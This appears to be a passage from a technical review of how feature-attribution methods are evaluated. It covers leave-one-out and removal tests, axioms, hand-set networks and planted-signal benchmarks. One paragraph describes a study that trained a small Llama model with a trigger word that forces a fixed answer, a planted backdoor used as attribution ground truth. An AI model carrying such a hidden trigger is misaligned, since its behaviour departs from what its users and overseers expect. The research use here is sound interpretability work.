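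*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses leave-one-out scores as the ground truth for judging layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Leave-one-out is another name for occlusion with single features. The paper's reasons for this choice are that leave-one-out measures an actual change in the model's output and doesn't depend on how the model is programmed.

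LRP scores can depend on the order in which a program computes the same function. For example, x₁x₂x₃ equals 24 at (2, 3, 4). A common LRP rule splits a product's relevance equally between its two factors. If the program first multiplies x₁ by x₂, then x₃ gets 12 and the other two get 6 each. If it first multiplies x₂ by x₃, then x₁ gets 12 and the others get 6 each. Leave-one-out gives each feature 24 in both programs. These scores add up to three times the output, so they aren't complete, but their shares are equal. With a zero baseline, IG and baseline Shapley also give equal shares, with a score of 8 for each feature.

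You and colleagues then compared two versions of LRP on BERT, a transformer they trained to classify the sentiment of short sentences (SST) and film reviews (IMDB). A transformer's attention weights determine how much each word draws on the others. AttnLRP passes relevance back through these weights, while CP-LRP treats them as constants. The table also includes attention rollout, which multiplies attention weights across layers. The first two columns of results give the average correlation with leave-one-out. The last two give the gap between the average output when the lowest-scored words are removed first and the average output when the highest-scored words are removed first. A larger gap is better.

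| Method | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Gap, SST | Gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| IG | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

On the short sentences, CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP does. You et al. switched between the two rules layer by layer and found that the improvement came mostly from the middle and later layers. They conclude that the way AttnLRP handles attention weights is a major source of error. On IMDB the two methods are nearly tied, perhaps because the words in longer texts are more strongly related.

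The gaps make it hard to accept leave-one-out as ground truth. Leave-one-out does worse than both versions of LRP on both datasets, and on IMDB its gap is only about half of theirs. Repetition is a plausible reason. If a review praises a film five times, deleting one compliment changes the model's output little, so leave-one-out gives low scores to words that matter a lot together. A method that correlates poorly with leave-one-out may therefore be better at finding such words.

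You et al. acknowledge that masking words may produce unfamiliar inputs. Their main measure is Pearson's correlation, which can't establish that shares are proportional, as the tests of sensitivity-n showed. They also divide each set of scores by its sum before comparing them. If the sum is negative, this reverses every sign, which may have pulled some of the averages towards zero.

### When measures disagree

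Tomsett and colleagues examined this kind of disagreement in 2020 by correlating the results of several measures. According to Gevaert and colleagues, Tomsett's group found that the results were greatly influenced by details such as whether pixels were replaced with zeros or random noise, and whether replacement started with the highest or lowest scores. They concluded that measures meant to capture an explanation's accuracy seem to capture different properties. Rong and colleagues call the agreement in that study alarmingly low.

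Disagreement alone doesn't show that the measures are bad. Suppose removing four features from a linear model lowers the output by 4, 3, 2 and 1. One attribution gives them scores of (4, 1, 2, 3) and another gives (2, 3, 4, 1). Removing only the feature with the highest score lowers the output by 4 for the first attribution and by 2 for the second, so the first looks better. Removing only the feature with the lowest score, which should matter least, lowers the output by 3 for the first and by 1 for the second, so the first looks worse. Both results are correct, because the first attribution identifies the most important feature and the second identifies the least important. Rong and colleagues likewise say that perfect agreement between removal orders may not be desirable.

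Some measures are also less independent than they seem. Gevaert and colleagues note that adding the highest-scored pixels first to a blank image is equivalent to removing the lowest-scored pixels first from the original, if all the pixels are used. The two procedures produce the same images in reverse order. They differ in practice only because researchers often stop early. Gevaert and colleagues stop after 15% of the pixels to avoid images that are too unnatural.

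In other cases the disagreement comes from an unfair comparison. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that removal tests for language models may penalize methods when their scores lead to different amounts of information being lost. A method could then get a better result because the test removed more of the text. The paper proposes adjusting for the expected information loss.

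*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) addresses the dependence on settings with Meta-Rank, a benchmark that evaluates attribution methods across several of them. Meta-Rank helps identify methods whose good results don't depend on a single favorable setting, but it doesn't show which setting suits a given question. A method that does moderately well in every setting may be a poor choice for someone who cares about one particular way of removing features.

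### Checking against a stated removal rule

The original argument still holds despite these objections if one narrows its conclusion. A few runs of the model are enough to check whether the scores are proportional to the output changes from setting each feature to zero, without knowing the correct attribution. Such a test can't establish that the features are important in some sense that doesn't depend on the removal rule.

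Papers increasingly report their results in this limited form. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter et al., 2026) treats removal tests as complementary evidence of what a model relies on, because the outcome can change with the baseline, region or removal order. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) describes its results as faithfulness under one image protocol, which uses square patches instead of the usual random pixels, and not as a general guarantee.

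A stated rule for removing features is most convincing when the removal could happen in practice. A bank's model will receive applications from people with lower incomes, and a medical model may have to make a prediction without a blood test result. Because these altered inputs are realistic, people may care about the output change for its own sake. A photograph with thousands of pixels replaced by grey is not a realistic input, so one needs a separate reason to care how the network responds to it.

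### Relying on axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues are more pessimistic, which is why they chose axioms. They report that every empirical test they could think of failed to distinguish between artefacts from altering the data, "a misbehaving model, and a misbehaving attribution method". Suppose covering a dog's ears with grey squares lowers the predicted probability of "dog" from 0.9 to 0.2, although the ears' attribution scores added up to only 0.1. The attribution method may have missed the ears, the network may react strangely to grey squares, or the network may rely on the ears far more than it should.

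Their wording describes the tests they considered and doesn't prove that no better test exists. They also say that artefacts are less of a concern for linear and logistic models, which are too simple to have strange interactions. Some of the three causes are more troublesome than others. A network that relies too much on ears is still the network we want to explain, so a high score for the ears would be correct. The hard part is separating the method's errors from the effects of the grey squares, and this difficulty arises only if the scores are meant to describe something other than the response to grey squares.

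Sundararajan and colleagues have a stronger case when they reject tests based on human judgement. Some researchers draw boxes around objects and measure how much of the attribution score falls inside. But a network may also use the background, as in Sundararajan and colleagues' example of a butterfly on a leaf, where IG also highlighted the leaf. Akter et al. make the same point about brain tumours. A map that overlaps better with a tumour supports a claim about location, but doesn't show that the classifier relies more on clinically relevant evidence.

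Stability tests have a similar problem. Researchers often fault an attribution method if its scores change when the image changes slightly. *Rethinking Robustness* objects that such tests largely ignore whether the network's output has changed too, and calls for a measure that exposes the method's weaknesses, not the network's.

Justifying a method by its axioms requires none of these tests, but it still involves the underlying choices. IG needs a baseline, and the images along its path may also be unnatural. Baseline Shapley satisfies nearly the same axioms, and choosing between it and IG depends on a judgement about pooled money or rising demand. Axioms also don't guarantee that scores will agree with the effects of removing features. In another experiment, You and colleagues applied IG to two small networks that computed the same function in different ways. IG gave identical scores for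 both, as one of its axioms requires, but the correlation of those scores with leave-one-out was −0.37.

### Starting from the simplest models

In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau object that the usual axioms are too restrictive. They consider methods that satisfy completeness and linearity and give unused features a score of zero. Under a further continuity condition, they prove that for smooth models with inputs between 0 and 1, the scores equal

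(x − x′) × gradient + remainder

where one may take the gradient at any point, and the length of the remainder is at most L · d · M / 2. Here d is the number of features, M is the largest curvature of the model, and L limits how much the scores can change when the model's outputs change slightly. If the model is linear, M is zero and all such methods agree.

This is weak evidence that the axioms are too strict. Agreement on linear models is desirable, and for a curved model with 10,000 pixels the bound permits enormous differences. The continuity condition also excludes IG. For example, the output of f = 0.001 · sin(1000(x₁ − x₂)) never exceeds 0.001 in size, but its IG scores at (1, 1) with a zero baseline are (1, −1), because IG depends on slopes and this function is steep. If the 1000 is replaced with a million, the outputs stay within the same range but the scores become (1000, −1000).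 So no finite L satisfies the condition for IG, the best-known method based on these axioms.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only linearity and start from a simple model whose attribution should be easy to agree on. The model takes two features, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. It returns 1 if x₁ lies between a and b and x₂ lies between c and d, and 0 otherwise. They give x₁ a score of d − c if it lies in its interval, and x₂ a score of b − a if it lies in its own. If the interval for x₂ covers nearly the whole range, the condition on x₂ is almost always met, so x₁ gets most of the credit.

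One can approximate any continuous model by dividing the square of possible inputs into many small rectangles, each with a constant output. By linearity, each feature's score is the sum of its scores for the rectangles. As the rectangles shrink, the score for x₁ approaches the average output over all values of x₂, with x₁ held at its actual value, and the score for x₂ likewise approaches the average over all values of x₁. For networks of rectified linear units, the paper also derives an exact formula in terms of the regions where the network is linear.

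For 2x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1), this gives x₁ a score of 2 + ½ = 2.5 and x₂ a score of 1 + 1 = 2. The ratio is 1.25 to 1, although x₁ has twice the effect of x₂. If the model is just 2x₁, the scores are 2 and 1, so the unused feature x₂ gets a third of the total. A starting point that looks natural for a rectangle can therefore violate proportionality even on a linear model.

Subtracting the model's average output corrects the scores in both examples, giving (1, ½) for 2x₁ + x₂ and (1, 0) for 2x₁. The framework allows this correction because it accepts any weights for averaging the outputs. But the corrected scores equal the output changes from replacing each feature with a baseline value of 0.5, so choosing the weights still amounts to choosing a baseline.

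Taimeskhanov and Garreau also use the framework to search for the best weights according to a measure of quality. They choose recall, which is the share of the features used by a linear model that get a large score. They acknowledge that computing recall requires a known correct answer, which isn't always available.

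## Tests on models whose correct attribution is known

Researchers can avoid some of the problems with removal tests by using a model whose workings they know. They can set a network's weights by hand, train a network on data with a planted signal, or choose a model simple enough to understand directly, such as a linear one.

| Source of the ground truth | Known for certain | Assumed |
|---|---|---|
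| Hand-set weights | The exact function that the network computes | Attribution methods behave similarly on trained networks |
| Planted signal | How the signal relates to the labels in the data | The trained network uses the signal, all of it and nothing else |
| Readable model | The exact formula, even after training | The chosen part of the formula, such as its weights, is the right standard for the scores |

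Potyka and colleagues used logistic regression weights as the correct answer, but these weights are the right standard only for scores that describe small changes.

The assumption that a network uses the planted signals can fail even when the network makes no mistakes. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on two images. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top left edge, and the other had a circle in the centre and another near the lower right edge. The network classified both images correctly, and still did when shown only the shapes near the edges. When shown only the central shapes, it did no better than chance. A benchmark that required high scores for all the shapes would penalize a method that correctly gave the central ones low scores. Two training images are an extreme case, but perfect accuracy on a larger dataset doesn't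 rule out the same problem.

### Setting the weights by hand

Zhang and colleagues therefore built networks without training them. Their basic component tests whether a whole number x is greater than i:

aboveᵢ(x) = ReLU( ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1) )

The function aboveᵢ(x) equals 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. The difference between above₄(x) and above₅(x) is therefore 1 only when x is 5, so it detects the number 5. Three such detectors, one each for a pixel's red, green and blue values, add up to 3 only if the pixel has exactly the chosen colour. Subtracting 2 and applying ReLU then gives 1 for that colour and 0 for any other.

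Further layers count the pixels of each colour. In the main task, an image contains four patches of different colours on a nearly black background, and the network predicts which colour has the most pixels. The ground truth is +1 for each pixel of the winning colour, −1 for each pixel of the other patch colours and 0 for the background. Another network counts white pixels on a black background and returns the remainder when the count is divided by 30, so 100 white pixels produce an output of 10. Its ground truth is 1 for white pixels and 0 for black ones.

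The colour network can also imitate the erratic behaviour of trained networks on unfamiliar inputs. Extra channels respond to any colour other than those of the background and patches, and random connections pass their signals to the counting layers.

Zhang and colleagues measured precision, the share of the total absolute score that falls on the correct pixels, and recall, the average size of the scores on those pixels after rescaling all scores to lie between −1 and 1. A method failed if its F₁ score, which combines precision and recall, was below 0.5. They point out that one failure shows that a method is unreliable on some networks of this kind, but passing doesn't show that it is reliable on all of them.

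| Method | Result on the colour network |
|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | Passed if signs were ignored, failed on positive or negative pixels separately |
| LIME, which scores whole segments of an image | Passed or failed depending on the program that divided the image into segments |
| IG and occlusion | Passed with the true background colour as baseline, failed with black |
| GradCAM, IBA and ExPerturb, which produce smooth maps | Passed on positive pixels, the only ones tested |

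The result for IG is the most useful. The background has the value 20 in each colour channel and looks almost black, but black itself is an unfamiliar colour that activates the extra channels. Zhang and colleagues knew the right baseline only because they had built the network, and nobody can look up which colour counts as empty in a trained network.

### Equal weights and actual effects

The ground truth in *AttributionLab* gives all white pixels the same value, which seems to specify how large their scores should be relative to each other. Recall partly tests this. If four correct pixels have scores of (1, 1, 1, 1) or (1, ½, ¼, ¼) and all other pixels score 0, precision is 1 in both cases, but recall falls from 1 to 0.5. However, the test rescales positive and negative scores separately, so it can't detect when all the negative scores are a hundred times too small.

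The value of −1 also has the wrong magnitude if the explained output is the probability of the winning colour. Suppose three colours have 100, 98 and 90 pixels. The network's softmax function makes each colour's probability proportional to e raised to its pixel count, so the winning colour gets 0.88. Removing one pixel of the second colour raises this probability by 0.07, while removing one of the third raises it by only 0.00002. The ground truth is −1 for both pixels, which matches the direction of their effects but not their relative size.

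The remainder network shows that the "correct amount" of attribution may mean little even when every weight is known. With 100 white pixels, removing any one lowers the output from 10 to 9, so occlusion gives each pixel a score of 1. Complete scores must add up to the output of 10, so if they are equal, each is 0.1. Both methods still give each white pixel the same share of the total. With 90 white pixels, the output is 0, so equal complete scores are all 0, even though the network counts every white pixel. Occlusion gives each of them −29, because removing one raises the output from 0 to 29.

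### Comparing removal tests with the ground truth

Because Zhang and colleagues knew the correct attributions, they could also evaluate the removal tests. They ranked the attribution methods by F₁ score and by each removal test, then calculated the correlation between the rankings.

| Network | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder network, adapted tests | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
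| Colour network, unfamiliar-input effect reduced | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Colour network, full unfamiliar-input effect | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

The remainder network needed adapted tests because removing 30 white pixels at once leaves its output unchanged. The adapted tests alter one pixel at a time and count a step as correct if it changes the output. The output changes exactly when the altered pixel is white, so these tests count the correct pixels. Their near-perfect agreement with the ground truth was therefore almost guaranteed, and we can learn little from it about removal tests on an ordinary network.

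Zhang and colleagues conclude from the other two rows that removal tests become unreliable when altered images are unfamiliar. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the ground truth in the last row includes only positive pixels, while the row above it includes both positive and negative pixels. The rankings printed in the appendix also don't reproduce these correlations. For insertion, deletion and sensitivity-n, they give 0.76, 0.67 and 0.43 with the reduced effect, and −0.36, −0.19 and 0.02 with the full effect.

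The change of ground truth may explain much of the gap. Comparing the insertion ranking from the last row with the F₁ ranking from the row above gives a correlation of 0.50 instead of −0.36. With only eight methods, moving one or two of them can also change a correlation a lot. Unfamiliar inputs can distort a removal test, as the IG result with a black baseline suggests, but these correlations are a poor measure of how much.

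### Forcing a network to use a planted signal

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) try to establish with certainty what a network has learned when its weights are trained rather than set by hand. They took photographs of two bird species and kept each label with probability r, flipping it otherwise. They then altered the images according to the new labels, for example by adding a watermark to every image in one class. With r = 0.5, the new labels are unrelated to the bird species, so a network that ignores the watermark has an expected accuracy of 50%. If a network gets 95% of a large test set right, it must be using the watermark.

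Earlier benchmarks lacked this safeguard. In one by Adebayo and colleagues, the background of each photograph was perfectly correlated with the label "dog" or "bird", and the benchmark treated the background as the correct attribution. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it was highly accurate when shown only the background, but also when shown only the animal.

One test used 100 networks trained on images with five types of alteration: watermarks, blurring, noise, and changes of brightness or hue. About 70 of the networks had an accuracy above 95%. For these, almost all the attribution mass should fall in the region where the alterations occur. SHAP did best, but it put an average of only 69% of the mass there when the region covered 40% of the image. Random scores would have put about 40% there.

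A similar test on beer reviews had a worse result. Zhou and colleagues changed every article to "the" in reviews with one label and to "a" in reviews with the other. The network classified over 97% of reviews correctly, but the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received only 8.6% of the total attention weight. Some researchers use attention weights as attribution scores.

High accuracy proves that the network uses something in the altered region, but not that it uses the whole region, since it might recognize a watermark by a single letter. Accuracy also depends only on the predicted label, whereas attribution scores explain a numerical output, such as a probability. If the background lowers a probability from 0.99 to 0.90, accuracy stays the same, but a good method should still give the background some attribution. Zhou and colleagues therefore have strong evidence that attention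 weights missed the articles, but a method that places 95% of its attribution inside the altered region isn't necessarily worse than one that places 100% there.

Recent benchmarks still often rely on accuracy alone to show which features a model uses. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places six kinds of geometric shape on pages from the *Where's Waldo?* books and uses each shape's outline as the ground truth. The networks reach about 99% accuracy, and the paper infers from this that they use the shapes and not the background. This is plausible if the backgrounds are unrelated to the labels, but a network may need only a corner to identify a square.

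It is safer to check that a model uses a planted feature than to assume it does. Sarpong and Commey describe how Bastings and colleagues plant particular words as shortcuts in a text dataset, verify that the trained model uses them, and only then test whether attribution methods rank those words near the top.

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model to answer with a single Chinese character whenever a prompt contained the word "bumfuzzle". They made two versions, one trained more aggressively than the other, and both gave that answer every time. The table shows the trigger word's score relative to the positive scores in the prompt.

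| Method | Ordinary version | More aggressively trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Shapley values, by sampling | 0.06 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| KernelSHAP, a regression-based estimate of Shapley values | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| IG | −0.01 | 0.04 |

The low occlusion result for the ordinary version casts doubt on the ground truth. Occlusion scores measure actual changes in the output, so either removing other words also changed the output, or part of the trigger word was enough to produce the answer when the rest was missing. A model can respond correctly to a trigger every time even if other words also influence its output. The more aggressive training fixed the occlusion result, but the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell to 8%, compared with about 50% for the original Llama model.

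Planted signals may also be unusually easy to find. *Feature salience* (2026) warns that artificial structures that stand out visually, such as lesions inserted into medical images, may make attribution methods look better than they are.

### Known sets and known amounts

Most of these benchmarks specify only which features matter. Suppose a model returns 2x₁ + x₂ and ignores x₃, and the ground truth is the set {x₁, x₂}. At (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, the scores (2, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0) and (50, 1, 0) all put 100% of the attribution mass inside the set. Such a benchmark can detect a method that gives credit to x₃, but it can't show whether x₁ should have twice the score of x₂.

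A low share inside the set can be just as hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues trained image networks to recognize shapes on textured backgrounds unrelated to the labels. IG put 95% of its mass on the shapes for a convolutional network but 68% for a vision transformer, which processes patches of the image with attention. The transformer may have used the background more, or IG may have explained it less accurately.

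Some benchmarks do specify amounts, although the amounts may not belong to the model under test.

| Benchmark | Model | What the ground truth specifies |
|---|---|---|
| *AttributionLab* | Hand-set | Which pixels matter, and in which direction |
| Zhou and colleagues | Trained | The region that contains the signal |
| *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* | Trained | The outline of a shape |
| *XAI-Units* | Hand-set and trained | Amounts for most tabular tasks, sets for images and text |
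| *AGOP-IxG* (2026) | Trained | Each feature's share in the formula behind the labels |
| *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* | Trained | Measured output changes |

*AGOP-IxG*, which tests a new gradient-based method, generates tables with 20 features. In its linear task, five features determine three weighted sums, and the label is the class with the highest sum, apart from some noise. The correct share of feature j is proportional to |wⱼ(xⱼ − x̄ⱼ)|, where wⱼ is its weight for the class and x̄ⱼ its average. These shares are precise for the formula that produces the labels, but may not be correct for a network trained on them. Adding 3x₁ to all three sums wouldn't change any label, so a network could compute its class scores that way and be just as accurate, with quite different shares.

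*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* avoids this problem by running the trained model. In one experiment, it removes parts such as wings or beaks from silhouettes of artificial birds and uses the change in output as the correct score. The design it builds on includes birds with missing parts in the training data so that the network is familiar with such images. To measure similarity, the paper takes the smaller of the correct score and the attribution method's score for each feature, then adds these up. If both sets of scores are scaled to sum to 1, this measure tests proportionality, because only identical shares get a perfect 1.

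But how the true amounts are measured can decide which method wins. In the tabular experiment, each of three features has values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and its correct score is the output change when it drops by one step. This is nearly the slope multiplied by 0.01, so the gradient was bound to do well. It scored 0.98, while IG scored 0.64 and KernelSHAP 0.60. Both used a baseline of zero, so they measured the effects of much larger changes than the ground truth did.

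*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review that lists 50 papers with synthetic datasets, notes that the ground truth in these datasets sometimes comes from gradients or Shapley values. Such a benchmark measures agreement with one attribution method, much as comparisons with leave-one-out do.

### A known formula with an interaction

When features interact, no single set of scores can match the change in output for every removal of features, even if the model's formula is known. Suppose a credit model multiplies salary x by 1 for young clients (c = 0) and by 3 for older ones (c = 1). At x = 1 and c = 1, with a baseline of (0, 0), the output is 3. Salary alone would produce 1, age alone would produce 0, and the remaining 2 appears only when both features have their input values. The formula doesn't determine how to divide this 2 between salary and age.

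Removing salary first lowers the output from 3 to 0, and removing age then changes nothing, so salary scores 3 and age scores 0. Removing age first lowers the output from 3 to 1, and removing salary then lowers it to 0, so salary scores 1 and age scores 2. Baseline Shapley averages the scores from the two orders, which gives salary 2 and age 1.

Lee and colleagues define their ground truth for such models by removing the continuous feature first, which gives (3, 0) here. For another task, where one feature cancels the effect of another, they remove the categorical feature first. Either order is defensible, but the choice affects which method looks best. On the hand-set interaction networks, IG had a mean squared error of 0.000 and Shapley sampling had 0.073. In the credit example, scores of (3, 0) have an error of 0 under the chosen order and 4 under the reverse, while the Shapley scores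 have an error of 1 under both.

IG's perfect result also depends on the network's outputs for inputs that never occur. The formula defines the output only for c = 0 and c = 1, but IG uses slopes at values in between. A network that computed x(1 + 2c) would match the formula at both values of c, but IG would give (2, 1), the same as baseline Shapley.

### Whether results carry over to deployed models

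One objection is that none of these models resembles a deployed one. Zhang and colleagues concede that their networks don't fully resemble trained ones, and none of the networks they built by hand is a transformer. Lee and colleagues likewise say that results on hand-set networks may not reflect real-world performance.

Their own comparison supports the objection. On the task with cancelling features, IG's error was 0.175 for the hand-set networks and 0.060 for trained ones. They suspect that trained networks spread the cancellation over many neurons, so fewer gradients become exactly zero. On the interaction task, the order was reversed, with an error of 0.000 for the hand-set networks and 0.084 for the trained ones. The trained networks had learned the formulas imperfectly, so part of the error measured on them may come from the networks and not from IG.

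The standard reply is that a method meant to work on any network should also work on a simple one. Zhang and colleagues write that a method that fails in a controlled environment "can be unreliable in the wild". This seems right as long as the ground truth describes what the method is meant to measure. If IG gives credit to background pixels because someone chose the wrong baseline, users have less reason to trust it on photographs, where the right baseline is harder to find. But a poor result against a ground truth that consists of slopes is no reason to trust IG less, because IG isn't meant to measure slopes.

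Simple models also help expose programming errors, because researchers know what the scores should be, which they wouldn't on an ordinary network. Lee and colleagues tested DeepLIFT on a network where some inputs add the same amount to every class score and so can't affect the predicted probabilities. These inputs should get scores of zero, but the version of DeepLIFT in Captum, a widely used software library, gave them large scores, with an average squared error of 62.9. Captum was applying a normalization step to the wrong layer, and correcting this reduced the error to zero.

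Good results on these models are harder to transfer to trained networks than bad ones. Zhang and colleagues found that a newer segmentation program improved LIME's results on their colour network, and they report that it also helped on two networks trained on ImageNet, including a vision transformer. But their evidence for the ImageNet networks was that the maps looked less noisy and closer to human perception, and a network may not use the features that people find natural.

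Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" as a compromise. Before analysing the actual model, the developers train models that are guaranteed to use a known feature and check that the planned attribution method finds it. For a hospital's X-ray classifier, they could flip half of the labels at random, add a faint timestamp to the images that are now positive, and retrain. If the method misses the timestamp, they shouldn't rely on it to find an unknown artefact in the real classifier. Even if it finds the timestamp, they don't know whether a region with 60% of the attribution mass accounts for 60% of the output.
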